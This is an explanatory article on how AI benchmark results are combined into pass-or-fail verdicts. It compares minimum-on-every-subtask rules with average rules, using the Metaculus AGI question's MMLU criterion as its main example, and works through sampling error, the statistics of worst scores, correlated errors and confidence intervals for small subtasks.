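# Worst-Subtask and Average Thresholds in AI Capability Evaluation

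## What does it mean to require a minimum score on every subtask?

Most evaluations of AI systems consist of many separately scored parts, called subtasks. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing systems) may cover dozens of academic subjects, and a safety test suite may put a model through dozens of scenarios. Reaching a single verdict, such as whether a system has reached expert level or needs stronger safeguards, requires a rule for combining the scores. An average lets strong subtasks make up for weak ones, while under a minimum on every subtask, one score below the minimum fails the whole evaluation. A system can pass under one rule and fail under the other, and chance affects the two rules differently.

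### The Metaculus rule and its change

One well-known forecasting question used both rules at once. In 2020 Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, asked when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Its definition of "general" included a score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. People without specialist training scored about 35%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

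The prediction market site Manifold still uses the older wording of the criterion. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the Metaculus question and requires "at least 75% accuracy in every task" and a mean of 90% across all tasks. Ånestrand (2025) quotes the same words in *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post of 4 February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stores a copy of the Metaculus page from 15 March 2026, which has only the 90% mean. Metaculus therefore seems to have dropped the per-subject minimum between those dates.

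Dropping the minimum can only make the criterion easier to meet, and on paper much easier. A system that answered perfectly in 50 subjects and guessed blindly in the other seven would average 90.8%. It would satisfy the newer wording but fall 50 points short of the old minimum in each of those seven subjects, which could include law. No real model has a profile like that.

Ånestrand listed OpenAI's GPT-4o at 88.7% on MMLU, just under the required mean. At about the same time, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that models already exceeded 90%. By early 2025 the mean was no longer much of an obstacle, so any remaining obstacle in the MMLU criterion was the minimum score on each subtask.

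The change is less likely to have moved the forecast by much. The Metaculus question has three other criteria: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine; robotic assembly of a detailed model car; and 90% accuracy on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark. A system has to meet all four, so loosening one can bring the date forward only if that criterion would otherwise be met last. Ånestrand judged in 2025 that robotics and APPS were the furthest off. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030.

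### Four rules

Suppose an evaluation has k subtasks with scores s₁ to sₖ. Let c be the minimum score for a single subtask, a the minimum average score, and m a number of subtasks. Evaluators mostly use four rules.

| Rule | A system passes if | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Every-subtask rule | each subtask reaches its minimum | min(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ c |
| Average rule | the mean score reaches a threshold | (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k ≥ a |
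| Any-subtask rule | at least one subtask reaches the threshold | max(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ c |
| Count rule | at least m subtasks reach their minimum | #{i : sᵢ ≥ c} ≥ m |

Researchers in educational and professional testing call the every-subtask rule "conjunctive", the average rule "compensatory" and the any-subtask rule "disjunctive". An evaluator can set a separate minimum cᵢ for each subtask without changing the logic.

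The every-subtask and any-subtask rules are special cases of the count rule, with m = k and m = 1 respectively. A count rule depends only on the m-th highest score, regardless of how far the others lie above or below the threshold. Statisticians call a value picked out by its rank an order statistic. On MMLU, the every-subtask rule depends on a single order statistic, the lowest of the 57 subject scores, while the average rule depends on all 57.

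An average can't be lower than the lowest score, so if the required average a is no larger than the required minimum c, any system that passes the every-subtask rule also passes the average rule, and the average rule adds nothing. Metaculus set the required average 15 points above the minimum, so a system could pass either requirement and fail the other. A system with 80% in every subject would have met the minimum but missed the average.

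An average can also be taken over either questions or subjects, and the choice matters for MMLU because its subjects differ in length. Professional law has more than 1,500 test questions, while many other subjects have about 100. A mean over questions therefore gives law roughly fifteen times the weight of a short subject, whereas a mean over subjects weights them equally. The Metaculus phrase "mean accuracy across all tasks" is most naturally read as giving subjects equal weight, which the notation above also assumes. The every-subtask rule avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use weights.

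Real criteria often put one rule inside another. The old Metaculus question applied an every-subtask rule to its four criteria, and its MMLU criterion contained both an every-subtask rule and an average rule. It used an any-subtask rule to decide when a system had met the criteria, so the question would resolve on whichever came first: a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system could meet them, or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

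Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question, nested the rules differently two years later. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), he and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would occur by the start of 2026. One event was itself defined by an every-subtask rule: a model or group of models had to score above 80.0% on every MMLU subject. Others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Anyone who took the bet would win if at least two of the seven events occurred, which is a count rule with m = 2 and k = 7. The result therefore depended on when the second event happened, however long the other five took. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

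Barnett also posted a retrospective that criticised the choice of events, including the MMLU one. Barnett wrote that the trend on the benchmark pointed to more than 90% within a few years, and that a score of 80% would not show high competency at any given task because guessing alone earns 25%. The point about guessing is fair, but the argument from the trend is weaker than it looks if the trend was in the overall score, as it presumably was. The MMLU event depended on the lowest of 57 subject scores, which an overall score of 90% does not closely determine. The average and the lowest score usually rise together as models improve, but the average can reach a given threshold much earlier.

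### The same scores under different rules

Suppose two systems take an evaluation with three subtasks: law, history and chemistry. One evaluator requires at least 75% on every subtask, while another requires a mean of at least 85%.

| | Law | History | Chemistry | Mean | Every subtask ≥ 75% | Mean ≥ 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 95% | 74% | 89% | fail | pass |
| System B | 84% | 80% | 82% | 82% | pass | fail |

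System A's mean is seven points higher than System B's, but A fails the every-subtask rule because its chemistry score is one point too low. System B scores lower than A in law and history and fails the average rule, but it passes the every-subtask rule comfortably. Both systems pass the rule that requires at least 75% on two of the three subtasks, but only A passes the rule that requires at least 95% on one.

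Which evaluator is right depends on whether excellent law can make up for mediocre chemistry in the work the system will do. But "75% on everything" is not simply stricter or more lenient than "85% on average", because in this example each rule passes a system that the other fails.

### True scores and observed scores

So far we have treated the scores as exact, but they never are. Suppose each subtask in the example has 100 questions. The 100 chemistry questions are a sample of the many the evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. A system's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and its observed score is the score it gets on the questions actually asked. An evaluator usually wants to know the true score but has to estimate it from the observed score.

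The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between the two. For a subtask of n questions, each right or wrong independently of the rest, a system with true score p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 questions and a true score of 74%, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or about 4.4 percentage points. With a true score of 98%, it is only 1.4 points, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. If the evaluator asks each question only once, models whose answers change between runs can add some further noise.

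Now suppose the figures for System A are its true scores. Its chemistry score is 74%, so it should fail the every-subtask rule. But it needs only 75 right answers out of 100, one more than its average, and under the binomial distribution (the distribution for counts of independent right and wrong answers) it gets at least that many about 46% of the time. Its law and history scores are so far above 75% that they almost never fall below it on a test. System A's pass rate under the every-subtask rule is therefore about 46%, where the pass rate is the probability that a system with its true scores passes. Each of these passes is a false pass, meaning that the system passes although its true scores do not meet the rule.

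If the developer then improves the system's true chemistry score to 78%, every true score is above the minimum and the system should pass. It still gets fewer than 75 chemistry questions right about 20% of the time, and each of those results is a false fail. The four-point improvement changes the correct result from fail to pass, while the actual pass rate rises from 46% to 80%.

The average rule gives much more consistent results for the original System A. Chance errors in the three subtasks partly cancel, so the standard error of the mean is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for chemistry alone. The true mean of 89% is four points above the threshold, so the system passes about 99% of the time. Part of this consistency comes from the numbers in the example, because A's true mean is further from the average threshold than its true chemistry score is from the chemistry minimum. A system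 with a true mean of exactly 85% would pass the average rule about half the time.

The lowest observed score is also biased downwards as an estimate of the true minimum, wherever the thresholds are set, while the observed mean is an unbiased estimate of the true mean. Consider a system with a true score of 80% in all three subjects. Over many repetitions, its observed mean will average 80%. With 100 questions in each subject, its lowest observed score will average between 76% and 77%, because the minimum is always the score with the least favourable random error.

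For this reason, requiring at least 75% on observed scores is different from requiring at least 75% on true scores. A system needs a true score of about 81% to have a 95% chance of getting 75 or more out of 100 on one subtask, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to aim that high. A system with a true score of 74% passes nearly half the time. The chance of passing rises gradually over a range of true scores that extends several points on either side of the threshold.

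The Metaculus question mixes the two kinds of score without distinguishing them. Its MMLU criterion is accuracy on a particular published dataset, which is an observed score. Its Turing test criterion requires a system that can pass "reliably", which is a claim about something like a true score, but a single demonstration is enough to meet it. A developer's statement that a system can satisfy the criteria would also count, even without a demonstration.

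The question also resolves on the first system to qualify, so every additional system is another chance for a lucky pass. If three developers each tested a system exactly like System A on a fresh set of questions, the probability that at least one would pass the every-subtask rule is 1 − 0.54³, or about 84%, although none of them should. Real models all face the same MMLU questions, so their luck is partly shared and the true figure would be lower.

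How much a false pass or a false fail matters depends on how the result is used. If passing earns a system the label "general", a false pass is an embarrassment for forecasters. When AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards, so a false fail is probably the worse mistake. Asking more questions per subtask would reduce both kinds of error, but only the part due to chance. Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, and a true score defined on questions "like those in the subtask" includes the effect of such mistakes, however many questions the evaluator asks.

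## How does the chance of passing fall as subtasks are added?

If a system must reach a minimum score on every subtask, each added subtask gives it another chance to fail. Under an average rule, added subtasks mostly make the result more reliable. How quickly the pass rate falls under the every-subtask rule depends mainly on how far the system's true scores are above the minimum and whether chance errors in different subtasks tend to go in the same direction.

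### The product rule

The lowest of k scores reaches the minimum c exactly when all k scores reach it. If the chance errors in different subtasks are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(min ≥ c) = P(s₁ ≥ c) × P(s₂ ≥ c) × … × P(sₖ ≥ c).

If a system has the same chance p of passing each of k subtasks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is pᵏ. Independence is a fair assumption if the evaluator draws separate questions for each subtask, since drawing easy law questions doesn't make the chemistry questions any easier.

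Suppose a system has a true score of 80% in each of 57 subjects, the number in MMLU, and must score at least 75% in every subject to pass. It answers 100 questions per subject, so it averages 20 wrong answers in each and fails a subject if it gives 26 or more. Under the binomial distribution, this happens 8.7% of the time. The system's chance of passing any one subject is therefore 0.9125, and its chance of passing all 57 is 0.9125⁵⁷, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of results are false fails, because every true score is five points above the minimum.

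This system passes an average rule with the same 75% threshold practically every time. The mean covers 5,700 questions, so its standard error is about half a point, and the true mean is more than nine standard errors above the threshold.

The table shows the pass rate under the every-subtask rule for other true scores and numbers of subtasks. Each subtask still has 100 questions and a minimum score of 75%.

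| True score in every subtask | 1 subtask | 3 subtasks | 10 subtasks | 57 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 76% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 82% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 18% |
| 84% | 99% | 98% | 93% | 67% |
| 85% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 84% |
| 86% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 94% |

Raising true accuracy by five points cuts the chance of failing a given subtask from 8.7% to 0.3%. This raises the pass rate by less than nine percentage points when there is only one subtask, but from 0.5% to 84% when there are 57 and the model must pass them all.

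Adding up the chances of failing each subtask gives the expected number of failures, λ. As long as each chance is small, the pass rate is close to e^(−λ). The system at 80% fails five subjects on average, so the estimate is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, compared with the exact 0.5%. At 85%, the expected number of failures is 0.17 and the estimate is 84%. This method also works when the subtasks differ in difficulty or length.

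A system that is equally good at every subject needs a true score of about 83.3%, well above the stated 75%, to have an even chance of passing all 57. It needs a little over 86% for a 95% chance, compared with about 81% if it were tested on a single subject. Requiring an average of 83.3% instead would keep the even chance at the same true score, but the pass rate would change much more sharply around it. Such a system's pass rate would rise from below 1% to about 99% between true scores of 82% and 84.5%, whereas under the every-subtask rule it rises from 5% to 94% between 81% and 86%.

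People set a minimum for every subject because a system may be better at some subjects than others. When its true scores differ, its chance of passing depends almost entirely on its weakest subjects. A system with a true score of 90% in 40 subjects and 80% in the other 17 has a mean of 87%. It hardly ever fails any of the 40, but its chance of passing each of the other 17 is 0.9125, so it passes overall about 0.9125¹⁷, or 21%, of the time. A system with a true score of 85% in every subject has a lower mean but passes 84% of the time. Both systems' true scores meet the minimum in every subject, so a rule that made no chance errors would pass them both.

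### How low the worst score falls

The product rule gives the chance that the lowest score clears a particular minimum. The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of the lowest score, including its average. Wu and Tong (2026), in *orderStatMoments*, an account of software for calculations with order statistics, print the general formula for the score of any rank. For the lowest of k independent scores with the same distribution, it reduces to the density

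k · f(x) · (1 − F(x))ᵏ⁻¹,

where f is the density of a single score and F(x) is the chance that a single score is no higher than x. Any of the k subtasks can be the lowest, which accounts for the factor k. That subtask lands at x with density f(x), and each of the other k − 1 has to land higher, with probability 1 − F(x).

Multiplying this density by x and integrating gives the expected lowest score. For normally distributed scores the integral has no simple closed form, but a computer evaluates it easily. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values of the expected highest score for up to 200 scores, which covers MMLU's 57 subjects. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the expected lowest score is equally far below the mean. The third column of the table applies these values to the system with a true score of 80% and a standard error of 4 points in each subject.

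| Number of subtasks | Expected lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Expected worst subject of the 80% system | Chance that all its subjects reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 76.6% | 76% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8% | 40% |
| 57 | 2.30 | 70.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 69.0% | practically zero |

Published values are worth checking before use. An online table from the University of Washington misprints the value for three scores as 0.34628 instead of 0.84628. Wu and Tong compared their results with 556 entries from seven publications and found some errors.

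The expected lowest score falls more and more slowly as subtasks are added. Doubling their number from 57 to 114 moves it from 2.30 to 2.55 standard deviations below the mean, a drop of one point for this system. Even for ten billion draws, Gwern gives a value of only 6.45 standard deviations. The fall slows because the normal curve has a thin tail. On average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the distribution lies below the lowest of k draws. Doubling k roughly halves this fraction, but halving an already small tail probability moves the lowest score only slightly further from the mean.

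The pass rate is far more sensitive to the number of subtasks than the expected worst score is. Doubling the number of equal subtasks squares the pass rate, which turns 84% into 71% and 0.5% into about 0.003%. For a system anywhere near the minimum, an evaluator who looked only at the expected worst score could badly underestimate the effect of adding a few dozen subjects.

For the 80% system with 57 subjects, the expected worst score is 70.8% under the normal approximation and 70.4% by exact calculation, because the binomial distribution has a slightly longer lower tail at this accuracy. The most likely worst score is 71%, and the worst score falls between 68% and 73% nearly nine times in ten. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the standard deviation of the extreme of a set of normal scores. For 57 scores,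 it is 0.46 of the standard deviation of one score, or about 1.8 points here. A worst score of 75% or more would therefore rarely happen by chance.

The best subject's score is misleading in the same way. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of a set of normal scores is twice the figure in the table. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 4.5 standard deviations for 50 scores and 5.0 for 100. With 57 subjects, the gap is about 4.6 standard deviations, or 18 points. A chart of this system's results would show a best subject at about 89% and a worst at about 71%, and readers would naturally look for an explanation in the training data, even though the system is equally good at all 57.

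### Approximations for large numbers of subtasks

Several formulas avoid the integral. Cook gives a convenient one, which puts the expected extreme at

Φ⁻¹((k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 57 subtasks it gives 2.29, which is accurate enough for any practical purpose. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, uses an expansion that shows the rate of growth more clearly:

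√(2 log k) − (log log k + log 4π − 2γ)/√(8 log k),

with natural logarithms and γ ≈ 0.577. The leading term alone gives 2.84 for 57 subtasks, which would put the 80% system's worst subject two points too low. With the correction the figure is 2.36.

Extreme-value theory approximates the whole distribution of the extreme of k normal scores. As k grows, this distribution, with suitable centre b and scale a, approaches the Gumbel distribution. If the required minimum lies b + ax standard errors below the true score, the pass rate approaches exp(−e^(−x)). *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) recommends b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) and a = b/(1 + b²). For 57 subtasks these are about 2.11 and 0.39, and the Gumbel mean, b + γa, is 2.33.

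The approach to the limit is slow. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that with the usual constants the error in the probability is less than 3/log k. For 57 subtasks that bound is 0.74, so it rules out almost nothing. Gasull and colleagues reduced the bound to 1/log k, which is 0.25 for 57 subtasks. Their numerical results for 10 and 1,000 draws imply that the largest actual error with their constants is below two percentage points.

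For the system at 80%, the Gumbel approximation gives a pass rate of about 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and even a small absolute error can matter when the rate is this low. The normal curve causes a larger error at higher accuracies, where the binomial distribution is more lopsided. It gives the 85% system a 91% chance of passing all 57 subjects, while the exact figure is 84%. At this scale an evaluator needs neither approximation, because the exact binomial probability and one multiplication per subtask are enough. The approximations are more useful for seeing how the lowest score behaves in general.

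### When subjects really differ

Real systems are better at some subjects than others, so their observed scores vary for two reasons. If chance errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add:

observed variance = variance of true scores + average squared standard error.

The 80% system is the extreme case, in which the true scores don't vary and the whole observed spread of 4 points comes from chance.

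The old Metaculus criterion required a mean of 90% and at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. Which threshold was harder to reach depends on the standard deviation of a system's observed subject scores. If those scores are roughly normal, the worst will be about 2.30 standard deviations below the mean. The thresholds are 15 points apart, so a system with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points (15/2.30) would reach both at about the same time as it improved. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it would typically meet the minimum once its mean reached 84%, so the 90% mean would be harder to reach. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would need a mean of more than 93% to get its worst subject up to 75%, so the minimum would be harder to reach.

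Part of the 6.5-point standard deviation is due to chance. At 90% accuracy and 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points, so the true scores have a standard deviation of √(6.5² − 3²), or about 5.8. About 79% of the observed variance therefore reflects real differences. If such a system gets 75% in its worst subject, the best estimate of its true score there, under the normal assumption, is 79% of the way from the 90% mean to the observed score, or about 78%. The subject is probably a real weakness, but a less serious one than it appears from the 75%, which is the score the Metaculus criterion would have counted.

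The figure of 6.5 also assumes a normal distribution, which can't hold for scores near the top of the scale. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, a normal distribution puts 6% of subjects above 100%. Real scores cluster just below 100% and have a longer tail of low scores, which makes the worst subject worse for the same standard deviation. A beta distribution is a standard choice for quantities limited to a fixed range. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of only about 5 points, it gives an expected lowest score of about 75% across 57 subjects. If subject scores have that shape, the minimum becomes the harder requirement at a smaller standard deviation than the normal calculation implies.

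The expected lowest score can be much further below the mean when scores are not normally distributed. For k independent draws from any one distribution, it can be up to (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) standard deviations below the mean, a bound that Gwern lists among the cruder estimates. For 57 scores the bound is 5.3, more than twice the value for a normal distribution. The expected lowest score can be even further below the mean if the scores are dependent. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (Papadatos, 2014) derives the best possible limit on the expected range when only the means and variances are known.

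Systems that exactly meet both Metaculus thresholds can have very different standard deviations in their subject scores. A hypothetical system with 75% in one subject and about 90.3% in the other 56 has a standard deviation of 2 points, while one with 100% in 34 subjects, 80% in one and 75% in 22 has a standard deviation of 12 points. The figure of 6.5 is a reasonable first guess for a system with many moderate strengths and weaknesses. It's a poor guide for a system with one conspicuous gap, which is presumably what a minimum on every subject is meant to catch, so judging such a system requires its individual subject scores.

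### Correlated errors

So far the chance errors have been independent. They can also move together within a single test, for instance if an awkward prompt format lowers all the scores in one run. The simplest model gives every pair of subtasks the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each score is then the sum of its true value, a shared error and a separate error:

sᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ),

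where μ is the true score, σ is the standard error, and Z and the eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The shared term Z raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it has no effect on which one is lowest or how far it lies below the others. It also averages zero over many tests. The expected lowest score is therefore

μ − σ · √(1 − ρ) · dₖ,

where dₖ is the value for independent scores, such as 2.30 for 57 subtasks. Correlation shrinks the expected gap by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain the mean and higher moments for every rank from the independent case in this way.

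For a given value of Z the scores are independent, so the product rule applies, and averaging the result over Z gives the overall pass rate. Ruben studied this quantity, the probability that none of n equally correlated normal variables falls below a given level, in *An Asymptotic Expansion for a Class of Multivariate Normal Integrals*. The table shows the results for the system with a true score of 80% in 57 subjects, using the normal approximation.

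| Correlation of errors | Expected worst subject | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 75.4% | 60% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.25 between subtask errors raises the expected worst score by little more than a point, but makes the system almost thirty times as likely to pass. Shared error also makes the worst score vary more. At a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 for independent errors, so all 57 scores have a real chance of exceeding the minimum together in a good run.

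Correlated errors make false fails less common but false passes more common, so they do not necessarily make the rule more accurate. A system with a true score of 74% in every subject should fail, and with independent errors it has practically no chance of getting 75% in all 57. If its errors were perfectly correlated, 57 subjects would protect against luck no better than one, and the system would pass as often as it passes a single subject, about 46% of the time.

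Real errors won't have exactly the same correlation in every pair of subtasks, but Slepian's inequality covers the general case for normal variables. If the true scores and standard errors stay the same, raising the correlation between the errors on any two subtasks can't lower the probability that all subtasks reach the minimum. So when no correlation is negative, the product rule gives the lowest possible pass rate. *Association of Normal Random Variables and Slepian's Inequality* (Joag-Dev, Perlman and Pitt, 1983) gives a simple extension that includes this result, and extends the theory to elliptically contoured distributions, a family that includes the normal and some distributions with heavier tails.

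Negative correlations could push the pass rate below the product, but a large number of subtasks can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. In the equal-correlation model, the correlation among 57 scores can't be lower than −1/56, which widens the expected gap by less than 1%. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* therefore treats independence as the worst case for the expected extreme of a large number of normal variables. These simple formulas don't apply when subtasks have unequal true scores and unequal correlations. For that case, *Analysis and Optimal Targets Setup of a Multihead Weighing Machine* (2015) adapts a 1972 result of Afonja to give exact expressions for the mean and variance of the minimum, although simulation is usually easier.

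An evaluator who knows nothing about the correlations can still put limits on the pass rate. It can't be less than one minus the sum of the chances of failing each subtask, and it can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest single subtask. These limits hold for any distribution and any form of dependence. For the system with a true score of 85%, the pass rate must be between 83% and 99.7%, so correlation matters only moderately and the product rule's 84% is close to the worst case. For the system at 80%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 91%. The closer a system's true score is to the minimum, the more its pass rate depends on the correlations, which evaluators seldom measure.

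### Correlation across systems

People could easily confuse the correlation between errors with the correlation between true scores across AI systems, which is much easier to measure. Systems that do well in law probably tend to do well in history too, because some systems are better than others at almost everything. This doesn't imply that the chance errors in law and history go the same way when one system takes the test.

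Suppose that half of all systems have a true score of 80% in every subject, the other half have 90% in every subject, and each takes the 57-subject test with independent errors. Across systems, the true scores in any two subjects have a correlation of 1, but the observed scores have a correlation of about 0.67 because chance accounts for a third of their variance. An analyst who took this 0.67 from published results and used it in the equal-correlation model for one of the weaker systems would get a pass rate of 52%. The correct figure is still 0.5%, because that system's true scores are fixed and its errors are independent.

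The population correlation does affect how many systems will pass. In this example about half of them do, because the stronger systems nearly always pass and the weaker ones hardly ever do. If each system instead had an independent, even chance of a true score of 80% or 90% in each subject, the average system would still have a mean of 85%, but its true score would be 80% in about 28 subjects, and fewer than one system in ten would pass. A forecaster who wants to know when some system will first reach 75% in every subject therefore needs to know how closely true scores rise together across subjects. A developer testing one finished model needs to know whether that model's errors are correlated across subjects.

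## How many questions does each subtask need?

The number of questions required depends on how far a system's true score p is above the minimum c. From the binomial standard error, a subtask needs roughly

n ≈ z² · p(1 − p)/(p − c)²

questions, where z is the number of standard errors that must separate the true score from the minimum. For a 95% chance of passing one subtask, z is 1.64. To pass 57 independent subtasks 95% of the time, a system has to pass each one with probability 0.95^(1/57), or 99.91%, which raises z to 3.12.

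The table gives exact binomial results for a system that is equally good at all 57 subjects. The last column gives the results for an average rule with the same 75% threshold on the same questions.

| Questions per subject | Questions in total | True score needed, at least 75% in every subject | True score needed, mean of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,140 | 94% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 5,700 | 86% | 75.9% |
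| 400 | 22,800 | 81% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 | 57,000 | 79% | 75.3% |

Using ten times as many questions cuts the excess over the minimum from about 11 points to 4. Halving the excess takes roughly four times as many questions, so removing the last few points takes a very large number. A system with a true score of 80% in every subject would need about 640 questions per subject to pass 95% of the time. That is more than 36,000 questions in total, while MMLU has about 14,000.

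An average rule needs far fewer questions. A system with a true score of 79% has a 95% chance of averaging at least 75% on about 260 questions in total, compared with 57,000 under the every-subtask rule. Most of the difference is a factor of 57, because the every-subtask rule needs enough questions for each subject separately. The higher z adds a further factor of (3.12/1.64)², or about 3.6. The comparison is a little unfair, because 260 questions are only four or five per subject, and we could learn almost nothing about any one subject from so few.

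### Dividing a fixed budget

Under an average rule that weights subjects equally, the standard error is smallest when the number of questions in each subject is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), but in practice this is barely better than an equal division. In the earlier example, the system has a true score of 90% in 40 subjects and 80% in the other 17. With 5,700 questions, the best division is about 91 for each strong subject and 121 for each weak one, which lowers the standard error of the mean by only 1%.

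Under the every-subtask rule, the pass rate depends heavily on how the questions are divided among subjects. By the formula for n, a subject at 80% needs 16 times as many questions as one at 90% to have the same chance of a false fail. Asking 32 questions in each strong subject and 260 in each weak one keeps the total at 5,700 but raises the pass rate from 21% to about 62%.

Dividing the questions unequally requires knowing in advance which subjects are weak, and it makes the test easier to pass in any subject wrongly assumed to be strong. If the true score in such a subject is 65%, the system has a 16% chance of reaching 75% on 32 questions, but only a 2% chance on 100. A developer who wants to pass will prefer the unequal division. An evaluator looking for unexpected gaps should be more cautious, and could reasonably insist on a minimum number of questions in every subject.

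Subject sizes in existing benchmarks follow neither principle. A system with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about one point on professional law, MMLU's longest subject, and almost never scores below 75% there. Most of its risk of failing comes from the subjects with about 100 questions. If the 14,000 questions were divided equally, each subject would have about 246, and the system would pass about 20% of the time, compared with 0.5% if each subject had 100.

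### Intervals for small subtasks

Evaluators usually estimate a true score by reporting a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent answers is approximately normal. Miller (2024) recommended it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most developers published scores without error bars. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models took 969 questions. Miller suggested that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, but most subtasks have far fewer.

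Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that the normal approximation breaks down on small evaluations. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept the normal method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small evaluations. But they point out that a large benchmark can still have small subtasks, and that each subtask needs its own analysis. For the old Metaculus criterion, that would mean using the normal method for the mean and a different method for the 57 subject scores.

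The alternatives are easy to compute. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate true score rather than by the observed score. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but is wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution. If every true score is equally likely beforehand, after S right answers out of n the true score has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution.

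| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% | 84–99.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% | 68–99% | 70–97% |
| 80 of 100 | 72–88% | 71–87% | 71–87% | 71–87% |

When a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. After 18 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval extends above 100%. Its lower end is above 75%, while the lower ends of the other three intervals are well below, so an evaluator who required the lower end to reach 75% would pass the model under the normal method and fail it under any of the others. With 80 correct answers out of 100, the choice of method makes little difference.

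Later work mostly supports Bowyer and colleagues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on a measure that combines coverage and width. The Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval (a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior) performed best for right-or-wrong scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against using the normal interval for high or low proportions in small samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which is about agents that operate computers, uses the Wilson interval and states that its coverage is close to 95% with as few as three attempts. That is true on average, but coverage can be more than ten points lower at particular success rates near 0 or 100%.

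### Related questions and repeated runs

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large, so the benchmark was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error increased by only 10%.

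If m questions share each source and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the score rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. On school mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for ten problems from each of ten templates. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

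Suppose a 100-question subject consists of 20 passages with five questions each, and the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.25. The variance of the subject score doubles, so the score is as precise as one from 50 independent questions. If all 57 subjects were like this, a system would need a true score of roughly 90%, instead of 86%, to pass 95% of the time.

A subtask's own results can't give a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in its score if its questions come from few sources. Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, every resample was the same, so the nominal 95% intervals never contained the true score. Estimating the correlation from earlier models' results on the same benchmark restored coverage to about 95%.

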